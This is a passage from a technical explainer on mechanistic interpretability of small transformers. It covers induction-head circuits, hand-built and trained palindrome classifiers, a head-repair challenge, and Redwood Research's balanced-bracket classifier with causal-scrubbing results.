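| start | none | near 0 |
| A | start | near 0 |
| B | A | large |
| C | B | near 0 |
| A (current position) | C | near 0 |

If the large value is 6 and everything else in the score is 0, the softmax gives B 99% of the weight. The OV circuit of head 1.0 then copies B to the last position and raises its logit. The direct term can't single out B because it compares the current token with the source token itself, so a head that relied on it would attend to an A and copy A.

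Without the start token, the first A could attend only to itself, so head 0.0 would record A as its own predecessor and head 1.0 would find a false match there. The start token also gives head 1.0 a position to attend to when there is no match.

In a longer sequence, the matching position needs a higher score to keep the same share of the attention weight. With 1,000 positions, a score of 6 gives it only 29% of the weight, and the score has to reach about 11.5 to restore 99%. If A has appeared twice, followed once by B and once by D, the simple circuit splits its attention between B and D unless the model also uses position to give the later one more weight.

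### Evidence from a model trained on text

Elhage and colleagues found this circuit in a two-layer attention-only model trained on ordinary text, not on an algorithmic task. Several layer-1 heads had significant K-composition with the same layer-0 head. That head attended mainly to the previous token, and less to the current token and the token two positions back.

To check that these heads match equal tokens and then copy the token they attend to, Elhage and colleagues looked at the eigenvalues of the matching matrix from the K-composition term and of the full OV circuit. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, but both of these matrices had overwhelmingly positive eigenvalues for the induction heads. Picking the heads for their high K-composition didn't guarantee this result, because a strong connection could also have had negative eigenvalues.

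They also ran the model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually follow each other doesn't help on such input, but the induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence. Virtual heads have little effect in this model, which also fits the proposed circuit, because the previous-token head changes where the induction head attends and doesn't need to supply the content that the induction head copies.

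### Models trained on synthetic sequences

The text model has many other things to predict, so its heads may do more than implement the minimal circuit. A synthetic task removes most of this complication. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer model with one head per layer on lists of item–label pairs. Each list ended with a repeat of one of the items, and the model had to give that item's label.

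Because there were only 32 tokens and 32 positions, the weights could be rewritten as tables showing how strongly each token or position attends to each other one. In the first layer, the largest entries connected each position with the one before it. In the second layer, they connected each token with the first layer's copy of the same token. This is the K-composition term from the worked example, visible directly in the weights with some noise.

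In *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) tested whether such a model had learned the rule or only the statistics of its training data. Their sequences had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 64. In each sequence, a random segment of 10 to 19 tokens appeared twice, surrounded by other random tokens. Some tokens were much more common than others. For the harder test, they made all tokens equally common and lengthened the segment to 25 tokens.

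The two-layer model first learned which tokens were common, which helped on the training distribution but not on the harder test. It then abruptly learned to copy and improved on both. The one-layer model learned only the token frequencies. The two-layer model also needed varied training data. When the repeated segments came from a pool of fewer than about 740, it failed to learn the copying rule within 20,000 steps, although it could memorise the segments if the pool was small.

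### Copying a position instead of a token

A second circuit gives the same answer by pointer arithmetic, which means moving a position from one place to another and calculating with it. A set of exercises in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series on interpretability, has readers build it by hand. On A B C A, with the start token at position 0, it works as follows:

1. At the second A, head 0.0 attends to the earlier A. Its query and key match equal tokens, and a further term keeps it from attending to its own position.
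2. It copies the position of the earlier A, which is 1, into the residual stream at the second A.
3. Head 1.0 turns the 1 into a 2 when it forms its query, attends to position 2 and copies the token there, which is B.

Linear weights can add one to a position if the model encodes position $t$ as points on circles, such as $(\cos\alpha t, \sin\alpha t)$. Rotating this point by the angle $\alpha$ gives the point for $t+1$. If the earlier A was at position $m$, the dot product of its rotated point with the key at position $j$ is $\cos(\alpha(m+1-j))$, which is highest at $j=m+1$. Positions on one circle eventually repeat, so the model needs several circles with different values of $\alpha$ to single out a position.

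Pointer arithmetic uses Q-composition, because head 0.0 writes at the destination and so changes the query of head 1.0. Layer 0 attends by content and layer 1 by position, the reverse of the previous-token circuit. In a clean model, attention patterns alone can therefore distinguish Q-composition from K-composition. At the second A, head 0.0 attends to the first A under Q-composition and to C under K-composition.

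The circuits also differ when A has occurred twice before. In pointer arithmetic, head 0.0 stores an average of the two positions, so the position after each earlier A gets only about half the usual score. In the previous-token circuit, both get the full score.

Pointer arithmetic requires position vectors in the residual stream, because head 0.0 has to copy one. The text model of Elhage and colleagues cannot use this mechanism because it adds position only to queries and keys. Rotary encoding, a common method that Song and colleagues used, also prevents it because it encodes position by rotating the queries and keys.

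*Induction heads—illustrated*, a walkthrough of both circuits, reports that the Q-composition version seems to form less easily even where it is possible. Consistent with this, the model of Muşat and colleagues learned the previous-token circuit, although it had position vectors in its stream and could have used either. The walkthrough adds that a model might reconstruct positions that its designers left out of the stream, but its author knew of no induction head that worked this way.

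### Why a small one-layer model is not enough

*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves a lower bound on the size of any one-layer transformer that solves this problem exactly. In this version of the problem, the model must output at every position the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a special symbol if that token has not appeared before.

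For a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, width $m$ and $p$ bits of precision per number, they showed that

$$h\,m\,p = \Omega(n)$$

where $n$ is the sequence length. In other words, the product must grow at least in proportion to $n$, even when the alphabet has only three symbols. With two layers, a constant number of heads, a constant width and a precision proportional to $\log n$ are enough.

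The proof turns the transformer into a way for two people to communicate. Alice has a string of $k$ bits and Bob has an index. Bob must determine the bit at that index from a single message from Alice. Because she doesn't know his index, her message needs at least $k$ bits.

Suppose Alice has the bits 1, 0, 1 and Bob has the index 2. They form the sequence

$$0\;\mathbf{1}\;?\;\mathbf{0}\;0\;\mathbf{1}\;?$$

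where the bold symbols are Alice's bits. Bob fills in the place before each bit, with a question mark before the bit he wants and 0 elsewhere, and the sequence ends with another question mark. The earlier question mark is followed by 0, so a model that solves the induction task outputs 0 at the end, which is the bit Bob wants.

Bob can calculate this output with only a short message from Alice. Both know that the last token is a question mark, so both know the query. A head's output is a weighted average of values, so Alice sends Bob the weighted average over her own positions and the logarithm of their total unnormalised weight. He combines these with the part from his positions to get the head's output. The message for all heads takes a number of bits proportional to $hmp$. Since it must contain at least $k$ bits, and $n = 2k+1$, the bound follows.

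The argument works only for a single layer, because there the key and value at each of Alice's positions depend only on her own bit and its position. In the second layer of a two-layer model, they can also depend on the preceding symbol, which a previous-token head has copied there. This K-composition supplies the information that the induction head needs, but the preceding symbol belongs to Bob, so Alice can no longer calculate her part of the protocol without him.

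The theorem holds for any function at the output, so it still applies when an MLP follows the attention layer. But it barely constrains models of ordinary width on short sequences. For a sequence of 63 tokens, Alice has 31 bits, while a single head of width 32 with 16-bit numbers gives $hmp = 512$. The bound therefore doesn't explain why the one-layer model of Song and colleagues failed on 64 tokens. A one-layer solution might exist at that size, even if training doesn't find it.

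*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each and no MLP are enough for the basic task. In its construction, the first layer needs only relative position and the second needs only token similarity, as in the previous-token circuit. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) extends the two-layer result to induction heads that match the last $k$ tokens, for any $k$, instead of just one.

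### How the circuit forms in training

Induction heads tend to appear suddenly in training. Song and colleagues measured how closely the main directions written by the first head matched those read by the second head's QK circuit. The match improved sharply when the model learned to copy. This links the sudden change to composition, but it doesn't show which part of the induction circuit delayed the others.

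*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) investigated this by intervening during training. The model had two attention-only layers with eight heads each, and was given sequences such as A 0 B 1 A, where the correct answer is 0. The letters stand for images of handwritten characters, which a separate network converted to vectors. The numbers are their labels, which changed from sequence to sequence.

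Accuracy first stayed at about 50%, because the model had learned to choose one of the two labels in the sequence but not how to tell which was correct. Accuracy then rose abruptly to 99.99% as induction heads formed. The model also did well on characters and pairs of labels that it had not seen in training.

The final circuit had more parts than the task required. Three layer-0 heads attended to the previous token, and each could support at least one of the strongest induction heads. Removing the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, yet that head reached 98% with all the other layer-1 heads removed. Singh and colleagues trained models with only one active layer-1 head. Each learned the task, but more slowly, so the extra heads sped up learning. The researchers also found some V-composition, which the minimal circuit does not use.

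To find out what caused the delay, they took the simpler model with one active layer-1 head, fixed parts of its computation in their correct form from the start of training, and let it learn the rest.

| Part fixed from the start | Part left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| Previous-token head | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 steps |
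| Copying | Previous-token head and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| Previous-token head and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth decline |
| Previous-token head and matching | Copying | Smooth decline |

Fixing only the previous-token head's attention pattern, and not what the head copies, had little effect on the curve. Singh and colleagues concluded that the sudden drop probably comes from three parts that must develop together: the previous-token head, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying of the label to the output.

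A simple calculation shows how this can produce a plateau. Suppose the three parts have strengths $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the loss is $\tfrac12(1-abc)^2$. Gradient descent then changes $a$ at the rate $bc(1-abc)$. If all three start at 0.01, the rate is about 0.0001, because strengthening one part barely reduces the loss while the others are weak. If $b$ and $c$ are already 1, the rate is $1-a$, and the loss falls smoothly from the start.

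The same method explained why some datasets delay the drop. Adding more kinds of characters slowed only the learning of matching, while adding more labels slowed only the learning of copying. These results suggest that copying can be as much of a bottleneck as matching, which earlier accounts had concentrated on.

Muşat and colleagues later derived the order in which the three parts emerge, using a simplified model that keeps each layer's output separate in the stream. They proved that if all weights start at zero and the data have no preferred direction, training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways, whatever the size of the model. In experiments, only three of the 19 became large, and these closely match the three parts identified by Singh and colleagues. When only those three were allowed to change, training followed nearly the same course but was slightly faster.

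For this three-parameter model, under further assumptions, they proved that copying to the output always emerges first, matching second and previous-token attention last. The reason is that untrained attention still moves some information:

1. At first, the second layer averages over the whole list. The average contains a little of the correct label, so the model benefits from copying it to the output.
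2. The first layer also averages over everything so far, so each label's position already contains a weak trace of its item. The second layer can learn to match on that trace.
3. Once matching and copying work, attending to the previous token pays off strongly, and the first layer learns it quickly.

With $N$ pairs in the list, learning to copy takes time proportional to $N$, while learning each of the other two parts takes time proportional to $N^2$. Doubling a long list therefore makes training take about four times as long, and experiments with the simplified model gave the same result. The parts may form in a different order in ordinary models, which start from random weights and learn from small batches. Still, the proof shows that the induction head can start to form before the previous-token head is finished.

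### Predicting errors from the circuit

A small experiment used a model's weights to find inputs on which the model would do badly. The model had two layers with four heads each and a residual stream of width 32. It learned to predict 24-letter strings, each made by repeating a random block of six letters four times.

The eigenvalues of its direct path were almost all negative, so each letter lowered its own logit for the next position. This usually helps, since a random letter is followed by the same letter only once in 26 times. It should raise the loss on blocks such as AABBCC, which are rare but valid inputs. The loss on such strings was 2.31, compared with 1.40 on random ones. The direct path may not cause the whole increase, though. In AABBCC, A is followed once by A and once by B, so an induction head that matches a single token can't predict which comes next.

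The attention patterns and K-composition of the layer-1 heads suggested that they copied from the first occurrence of a letter. This led to a second prediction, that in a string opening with two different blocks, such as XYZRST ABCDEF, the model would continue the first block more readily than the second. Its loss on the last 12 letters was 0.73 when they repeated the first block and 6.42 when they repeated the second. Guessing evenly among 26 letters would give a loss of 3.26. A general induction circuit would handle both cases, but the training strings never required one because copying from the first block always gave the right answer.

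## Classifying palindromes

A palindrome reads the same in both directions, like a b c c b a. To recognise one, a model has to compare the first token with the last, the second with the second to last, and so on. Every pair must match, so the model also has to combine the results into a single answer, unlike an induction head, which has to find one match in the sequence.

Callum McDougall opened his series of monthly puzzles with this task in July 2023. His model has two layers with two heads each. Every input has 22 positions, with START at position 0, END at position 21 and twenty ordinary tokens in between. The model gives its yes-or-no answer at END. Position $j$ mirrors position $21-j$, so position 1 pairs with position 20, and position 10 with position 11.

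Alejandro Acelas, who later built a challenge around the trained model, reports that it fails on certain sets of sequences but doesn't say which. He also doesn't describe what any of the heads do and leaves it to McDougall to explain the learned mechanism. A transformer built by hand can show that two layers are enough for the task, but it isn't evidence of how McDougall's model solves it.

### A hand-built design: comparing the pairs in layer 0

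In this design, layer 0 compares the two tokens of each pair and layer 1 collects the results at END. One head per layer is enough. The attention score of head 0.0 for a destination $i$ and a source $j$ has three parts:

$$s_{ij} = 10\,[\,j = 21-i\,] \;+\; 10\,[\,x_i = x_j\,] \;+\; 15\,[\,j = 0\,]$$

Each bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise, and $x_i$ is the token at position $i$. A single head can add these terms because the residual stream contains both the token and the position, and the QK circuit can compare each separately. The scores are exact if different tokens have perpendicular embeddings and different positions have perpendicular position vectors.

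Finding the mirror position is a linear operation, like finding the next position in pointer arithmetic. With the same circular encoding of positions, the model uses a reflection instead of a rotation to map $t$ to $21-t$. The dot product of the reflected point for $i$ and the key at $j$ is $\cos(\alpha(21-i-j))$, which is highest at $j=21-i$. The model again needs several circles.

For example, the following scores apply at position 14 if it holds the token c. Its mirror is position 7.

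| Source | Mirror part | Equal-token part | START part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| START | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Position 7, if it holds c | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Position 7, if it holds d | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Any other position holding c | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Any other position holding another token | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The START score lies between 10 and 20, so only a source with both properties scores above it. If the pair matches, the mirror position scores 5 higher than START, and START gets about $e^{-5}$ of the weight, or 0.007.

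If the pair doesn't match, START has the highest score, and its share depends on how many sources score 10. With $k$ such sources, the share is

$$\frac{1}{1+k\,e^{-5}}$$

The smallest possible $k$ is 2, because the mirror position always scores 10 and so does position $i$ itself, whose token matches itself. START then gets 0.987 of the weight. The largest possible $k$ is 20, which gives START 0.881. This happens at position 20 of a string made of a b followed by nineteen a's, where the b scores 10 for being at the mirror position and each a scores 10 for matching the token at position 20.

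The OV circuit of head 0.0 writes a fixed vector when the head attends to START and nothing when it attends elsewhere. At each position, the vector is therefore scaled by the fraction of attention on START. This fraction serves as a mismatch signal, since it is about 0.007 for a matching pair and at least 0.88 for a mismatched pair.

With a causal mask, positions 1 to 10 can't attend to their mirrors, which come later in the sequence. Positions 11 to 20 can, and they include one member of every pair, so layer 1 only needs to read the signal there.

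### Collecting the results at END

Head 1.0 can bring the signal to END by V-composition. It attends equally to positions 11 to 20 and copies the signal into a new direction of the stream, so END receives the average of ten values. For a palindrome, that average is 0.0067. If one pair doesn't match, it is at least

$$\frac{9\times 0.0067 + 0.881}{10} = 0.094$$

The output then needs a threshold between the two values. With a threshold of 0.05 and a scale of 100, the "no" logit minus the "yes" logit is $100\,(\text{average}-0.05)$. This is −4.3 for a palindrome and at least 4.4 for a string with one mismatched pair, so the model gives the right answer a probability of about 99% in both cases. END's embedding is the same in every input, so the direct path can supply the constant term.

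In the path expansion, the input-dependent part of the answer comes entirely from one virtual head, which moves content from START to END through positions 11 to 20. START is the same in every input, so only the amount of content that reaches END carries information about the string. That amount depends on the layer-0 attention pattern, so looking only at the virtual head's OV matrix would not reveal any comparison between tokens.

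Head 1.0 can also use K-composition, where the mismatch signal changes where END attends. The head's query adds 20 times each source's signal to that source's score. The second-half position of a matching pair then scores 0.13, and that of a mismatched pair scores at least 17.6. Terms that depend only on position set START's total score to 10 and keep END and positions 1 to 10 at or below 0. These terms are needed because START attends to itself in layer 0 and so also carries the signal.

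START is now a resting position. In a palindrome, it outscores all ten positions in the second half, which together get 0.0005 of the weight. If one pair is mismatched, its position in the second half gets at least 0.9995 of the weight. The OV circuit writes a "no" vector from any of positions 11 to 20 and nothing from START. The position vectors are enough to distinguish these cases, so the value doesn't depend on layer 0's output.

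| Quantity that reaches END | Palindrome | One mismatched pair | Ten mismatched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average signal (V-composition) | 0.0067 | 0.094 or more | 0.88 or more |
| Attention to positions 11–20 (K-composition) | 0.0005 | 0.9995 or more | 0.9999 or more |

With V-composition, the result grows with the number of mismatched pairs, so a string with only one is the hardest to classify. One mismatched pair has nearly the same effect as ten under K-composition, because the softmax gives almost all the weight to any positions that score higher than START. K-composition also produces a much wider margin, so smaller output weights are enough.

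The two versions give the same answers, but END's attention pattern is identical for every input in the V version and changes with the string in the K version. If researchers remove head 0.0 while freezing the layer-1 attention pattern, the K version still answers correctly, while the V version classifies every string as a palindrome. Path patching the layer-0 output from a non-palindrome into head 1.0 changes the V version's answer only through the values and the K version's only through the keys. A trained model could mix the two, for instance by averaging over the second half with extra weight on mismatched positions.

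### Why subtracting the mirrored token is not enough

A simpler layer 0 might seem to do the same job. Head 0.0 could attend to the mirror position, regardless of the token there, and subtract that token's embedding from the stream. If a position holds a and its mirror holds b, the stream there would then contain $e_a - e_b$, which is zero exactly when the two tokens are the same. Layer 1 would only have to detect a nonzero vector.

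One attention head can't do that by itself. END has the same token and position in every input, so unless a layer-0 head changes it, END's query is fixed. A fixed query reads the keys along one direction, $u$. Writing $u_a$ for the dot product of $u$ with $e_a$, the scores of the two possible orders are

$$u\cdot(e_a-e_b) = u_a-u_b, \qquad u\cdot(e_b-e_a) = -(u_a-u_b)$$

The pair (b, a) gets the negative of the score for (a, b), so if (a, b) raises END's attention to a position, (b, a) lowers it.

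The numbers below are for $u_a = 5$, $u_b=-5$ and a score of 5 for START, excluding the positions that END never attends to.

| String | Score at the mismatched position | Attention to positions 11–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Palindrome | none | 0.063 |
| One mismatched pair, (a, b) | 10 | 0.993 |
| One mismatched pair, (b, a) | −10 | 0.057 |

The pair (b, a) gives a slightly lower value than a palindrome, so any threshold that detects (a, b) misses (b, a). A larger vocabulary doesn't help, because every mismatched pair has a reversed counterpart with the opposite score. No choice of $u$ can therefore give positive scores to more than half of the mismatched pairs.

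V-composition also fails, because opposite mismatches cancel. In the string a b a b, both pairs are mismatched, but their differences are $e_a-e_b$ and $e_b-e_a$, which average to zero. END therefore receives what it would receive from a palindrome. The same happens with any string whose second half is a reordering of the first, because the average depends only on how often each token occurs in each half.

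A second layer-1 head that reads the direction $-u$ solves the problem for K-composition. It attends to (b, a), while the first head attends to (a, b). In the example above, the two heads together give positions 11 to 20 a total weight of 0.13 for a palindrome and 1.05 for either mismatch. Two heads are also enough for a larger vocabulary if $u$ gives every token a clearly different value. McDougall's model has two heads in layer 1, so it could use this arrangement, but the number of heads doesn't show that it does.

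A non-linear step between the two layers could also remove the sign. An MLP can compute $\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$, the absolute value of $x$, which is the same for both orders. Even LayerNorm can help, because it divides by the size of the vector. If the embeddings are perpendicular and have length 1, the difference $e_a - e_b$ has length $\sqrt2$. If the rest of the stream is a constant vector of length 1, perpendicular to that difference, a mismatch in either order increases the total length from 1 to $\sqrt3$. LayerNorm then shrinks the constant part to 0.58 of its length for a matching pair, and a later head could read that reduction.

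The equality test in the hand-built design avoids the problem in layer 0, where the query and the key both vary with the input. Their product can therefore test whether two tokens are equal, and swapping the tokens doesn't change the result. The softmax then turns the score into a signal that is always positive.

### Subtraction with powers of two

Another hand-built design makes subtraction work for strings of 0s and 1s. Camposampiero, Hilmarsson and colleagues (2022), in *Overcoming Theoretical Limitations of Soft Attention*, a student project at ETH Zürich, treat each half of the string as a binary number and check whether the two numbers are the same. Their transformer has special tokens at both ends and no causal mask, and it gives its answer at position 0. It works in four steps:

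1. The position vectors mark which half each position belongs to. The first layer's MLP combines this mark with the token, so that later components can tell a 1 in the first half from a 1 in the second.
2. In the second layer, one head gives each position twice the weight of the position to its left, and adds up the 1s in the first half.
3. The other head gives each position twice the weight of the position to its right, and subtracts the 1s in the second half. Both members of a pair therefore have the same weight.
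4. The output layer checks whether the result is exactly zero.

With $n$ for the total number of positions, the result is

$$s=\frac{1}{2^n-1}\sum_{\text{mismatched pairs}} \pm\, 2^i$$

where $i$ is the position of the pair's member in the first half. The sign is plus if that member is a 1 and minus if it is a 0. Mismatches can't cancel each other because each power of two is larger than the sum of all the smaller ones. For the string 0 1 0 1, which fills six positions with its two special tokens, the first half contributes 4/63 and the second half subtracts 2/63. The result is 2/63. Equal weights would have given zero, because each half contains one 1.

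For 1 0 1 0, the result is −2/63, so the sign problem now occurs at the output instead. A single threshold can't separate zero from both positive and negative values. Camposampiero and colleagues therefore replace the usual sigmoid with a function that returns 1 only if $s$ is exactly zero, which they acknowledge is non-standard.

The doubling weights also require high numerical precision. At 22 positions, a mismatch in the outermost pair changes $s$ by only $2/(2^{22}-1)$, or about 0.0000005. In the design based on equality, one mismatch changes the average at END by at least 0.087. Camposampiero and colleagues tested their transformer on lengths from 1 to 200. It was perfect up to 37 positions, but rounding errors began at 38, and by about 70 it did no better than guessing.

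The first layer's attention does nothing in this design, so no heads compose. At short lengths, a transformer can therefore recognise palindromes without composition, and solving the task is not in itself evidence that a model's heads compose.

The communication argument that Sanford and colleagues used for induction heads also explains why a one-layer transformer must be larger to classify longer strings. Alice has the first half of the string and sends a message to Bob, who has the second half and must decide whether the whole string is a palindrome. If Alice sent the same message for two different first halves, Bob would give the same answer for both, even when his half mirrors only one of them. Her message must therefore distinguish all possible first halves, which takes at least one bit per token in her half when the vocabulary has two tokens. This gives the same lower bound on the size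 of a one-layer transformer as for induction heads. At twenty binary tokens, however, Alice's message needs only ten bits, so the argument doesn't rule out a one-layer solution for inputs as short as McDougall's.

The equality-based design also needs larger scores for longer strings, as an induction head does, but the increase is much smaller because the gaps between its three scores have to grow only with the logarithm of the length. With gaps of 5, START's share at a mismatched pair can fall to 0.50 with 150 tokens and to 0.13 with 1,000. Raising the gaps to 8.9 restores the share to 0.88 at 1,000 tokens.

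Camposampiero and colleagues say the same difficulty underlies a 2020 proof by Hahn about what transformers can't recognise in very long inputs. The proof relies on the fact that changing one token in an input of length $n$ affects the output only in proportion to $1/n$. They found that multiplying the attention scores by $\log n$ let trained models handle new lengths on a much easier task, checking whether the first token of a string is a 1.

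### What training finds, and which errors it leaves

Camposampiero and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers of width 16 on strings of fixed length, from 10 to 1,000 tokens. The models learned to check the first token and to recognise strings containing exactly one 1. On palindromes, their accuracy, averaged over 20 runs, stayed near 50% for all 100 epochs. McDougall's model learned the task at 20 tokens, so some transformers can learn it, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the reason for the different results.

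The choice of examples is one possible reason. Only one in 1,024 random strings of twenty binary tokens is a palindrome, so a model trained on random strings could reach 99.9% accuracy by always answering "no". To avoid this, Camposampiero and colleagues generated palindromes directly and made the negative examples by changing a single token in a palindrome. This removes the easy answer but makes every negative example as hard as possible.

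Easier negative examples can hide a serious fault. A model with the one-sided layer-1 head described above, which detects (a, b) but not (b, a), would be wrong on only about 5.5% of random binary strings. The head detects no mismatch in three-quarters of pairs, because half of all pairs match and another quarter are mismatched in the direction it misses. It therefore detects no mismatch in any of the ten pairs in 5.6% of strings, and 0.1% of strings are real palindromes. On palindromes with one token changed at random, the model would be wrong half the time.

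The gap is even larger with ten different tokens. Fewer than one random string in 100 million then has exactly one mismatched pair, so a random test set would almost never include the strings that best test whether the model checks every pair. A model can therefore have high overall accuracy and still fail on all of these strings, so researchers have to construct them to check for this failure.

### Repairing a head by hand

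Acelas used McDougall's model in a challenge that tests whether people understand a circuit well enough to rebuild part of it. It is the easiest of three challenges he designed during a research fellowship of the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative. All three follow the format of capture-the-flag contests in computer security, in which participants prove they have solved a problem by recovering a hidden string of text. Acelas wanted a similarly clear criterion for interpretability.

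He set all the weights of one layer-0 head to zero, which makes the ablation permanent. Participants must write new weights for the head so that the model classifies palindromes again. They may not use gradient descent in any form or look at the original weights. They may read McDougall's explanation of the mechanism, but Acelas advises against it in most cases because it makes the task much easier. A competition site scores the submitted weights automatically on held-out sequences.

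His post describes the missing head as the first head of layer 0 but labels it H0.1. If heads are counted from zero, the first head is H0.0. Participants can determine which head is missing by checking which head's weights are zero.

A natural way to approach the repair is to work backwards from the heads in layer 1:

1. For K-composition, multiply END's stream by a layer-1 head's QK circuit, which gives $k = W_{QK}^T x_{\text{END}}$. Adding a vector $v$ to the stream at a source position changes its attention score by $k\cdot v$, so $k$ is the direction in which a new signal has the most effect.
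2. For V-composition, multiply the layer-1 head's OV circuit by the unembedding. The product shows which directions at a source position raise the "yes" or "no" logit once the head has moved them.
3. Run the damaged model on palindromes and near-palindromes to find out which mismatches the remaining layer-0 head still signals.
4. Choose a QK circuit for the new head that picks out the missing comparisons, and an OV circuit that writes the result in the directions found in the first two steps.

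This reverses the use of the composition score, because the later heads are fixed and the participant chooses what the earlier head writes. In the Transformer Circuits Thread exercises, readers practise similar skills on an empty model, for instance by building a virtual head from two previous-token heads. The repair is harder because the other three heads already have trained weights, which may be noisy or serve several purposes. The new head also has a limited number of query and key dimensions, so it may not be able to reproduce the exact scores of a hand-built design.

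Acelas says reverse engineering indicates that perfect accuracy is possible, even though the original model failed on some inputs. His post doesn't include repaired weights, and no one seems to have published a repair that would confirm the claim.

A repair with perfect accuracy would show that the rest of the model can classify every palindrome, given the right input from one layer-0 head. It would also be good evidence that the participant knew which directions layer 1 reads, because a signal written in the wrong direction would normally have no useful effect. Weights have to specify these directions, which a verbal explanation of the circuit can leave vague.

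Fixing the errors by changing a head would not show that the original head caused them. For example, if the hand-built V-composition design had an output threshold of 0.10 instead of 0.05, it would wrongly accept the string of twenty a's with a b at position 1, whose average signal is 0.094. It would correctly reject the string with the b at position 20, whose average is 0.105. The fault is in the last step, but a participant could compensate for it in layer 0 by doubling what head 0.0 writes. The averages would then be 0.013 for a palindrome and at least 0.188 for any other string, so the threshold of 0.10 would separate them.

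A repair also would not show how the original head worked. The trained head might subtract tokens while its replacement tests them for equality, and both could write a usable signal. A participant might even find working weights without understanding them, since the rules exclude gradient descent but not every other kind of automatic search. Acelas says he hoped understanding the model's internals would be central to finding a solution.

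A model can also score perfectly on the held-out sequences without classifying every possible sequence correctly. A computer can check all 1,048,576 binary sequences of length 20. With a vocabulary of ten tokens, there are $10^{20}$ sequences of that length, too many to check, so the result depends on whether the test set includes enough near-palindromes.

People who study the same small transformer closely can disagree about how it works. *thoughts about the mechanistic interpretability challenge 2*, a post on another interpretability puzzle, reports an initial suspicion that an earlier solution was incomplete and perhaps mostly wrong, and lasting uncertainty about parts of it. In the palindrome challenge, the original weights are public, so participants can compare their repaired head with the original once they have finished. If both heads write nearly the same signal along the directions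 that layer 1 reads, and differ only on the strings that the original model got wrong, the repair has probably recovered the original mechanism and corrected it. If the signals differ on most strings, the participant has found a second way to solve the task.

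## Checking balanced brackets and 2-SAT formulas

A string of brackets is balanced if every opening bracket has its own closing bracket later in the string, as in (()()). Unlike in a palindrome, where each token's partner sits at a fixed mirror position, a bracket's partner depends on the brackets in between, so a head can't find it by position alone. One small trained classifier counts brackets instead of looking for partners. Attention computes the counts, and MLPs use them to classify the string as balanced or unbalanced.

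### Two conditions for balance

With only one type of bracket, a string is balanced exactly when it meets two conditions:

1. It has as many closing brackets as opening ones.
2. No closing bracket comes too early, which means that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

The string `)(()` meets the first condition but not the second, because its first bracket has nothing to close. If the totals are equal, one can also check the second condition from the right. The opening brackets must never outnumber the closing ones in any stretch that runs to the end of the string.

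Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a three-layer transformer on this task and worked out how the model solves it. The classifier later became an exercise in ARENA's course. The study guide *Small models* assigns the part of that exercise on the classifier's "total elevation circuit", which checks the first condition.

### From tallies to a verdict

The model has two heads per layer and no causal mask. A BEGIN token stands at position 0, up to 40 brackets follow, and the model gives its answer at BEGIN. On random strings, about a quarter of them balanced, it is right 99.99% of the time. According to Redwood's account, it works in three stages:

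1. At each position, head 0.0 spreads its attention roughly evenly over that position and all later ones. Its OV circuit writes some vector $u$ for an opening bracket and nearly $-u$ for a closing one. If $p$ is the share of opening brackets from that position to the end, the head therefore adds about $(2p-1)\,u$ to the stream.
2. The MLPs of layers 0 and 1 turn $p$ into yes-or-no features. At position 1, where $p$ covers the whole string, they test whether it is exactly 0.5. At every position, they test whether it is at most 0.5.
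3. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 copy the result for the totals from position 1 to BEGIN. Head 2.1 attends to positions where $p$ was above 0.5 and writes evidence against balance at BEGIN.

For the string)(() the tallies are as follows.

| Position | Bracket | Opening brackets from here to the end | $p$ | $2p-1$ | At most 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | 3 of 6 | 0.50 | 0 | yes |
| 2 | ) | 2 of 5 | 0.40 | −0.20 | yes |
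| 3 | ) | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0 | yes |
| 4 | ( | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 | no |
| 5 | ( | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 0 | yes |
| 6 | ) | 0 of 1 | 0.00 | −1.00 | yes |

The totals are equal, so heads 1.0 and 2.0 pass a favourable result to BEGIN. But head 2.1 detects the failure at position 4, so the model rejects the string. In the balanced string (()()), $p$ never rises above 0.5.

The MLPs are necessary because both tests are non-linear. At position 1, too many opening brackets and too many closing ones give multiples of $u$ with opposite signs, so a linear readout can't detect both. A palindrome model that subtracts mirrored tokens has the same problem. Averaging the raw tallies wouldn't work for the second condition, because negative values can outweigh a positive one. In the table, the values of $2p-1$ add up to −0.87 even though one of them is positive. Applying $\max(0, 2p-1)$ at each position before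 averaging leaves only the positive value, 0.33.

Heads 1.0 and 2.0 use V-composition, since they move a result that began with head 0.0. Head 2.1 also uses K-composition, because it attends to the failed positions. In each case, the information passes through an MLP between the heads, which composition scores don't account for.

Using shares instead of a running count makes some failures hard to detect. For example, the string )( followed by 38 balanced brackets fails only at position 2, where 20 of the remaining 39 brackets are opening ones and $p$ is 0.51. The model has another way to catch this string, because the features at position 1 also record whether the first bracket is an opening one.

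### How much of the model the explanation recovers

The Redwood researchers tested their account with causal scrubbing, which replaces a component's output with its output on another string that has the same property. They scored the results on a scale where 100% is the intact model's loss (0.0003) and 0% is the loss after shuffling the model's answers among the strings (4.30).

| Hypothesis | Loss | Share recovered | Accuracy |
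|---|---|---|---|
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 test for equal totals, head 2.1 for early closing brackets | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The same, but heads 1.0 and 2.0 also test whether the first bracket is an opening one | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| In addition, heads 1.0 and 2.0 get the totals from head 0.0 at position 1 | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
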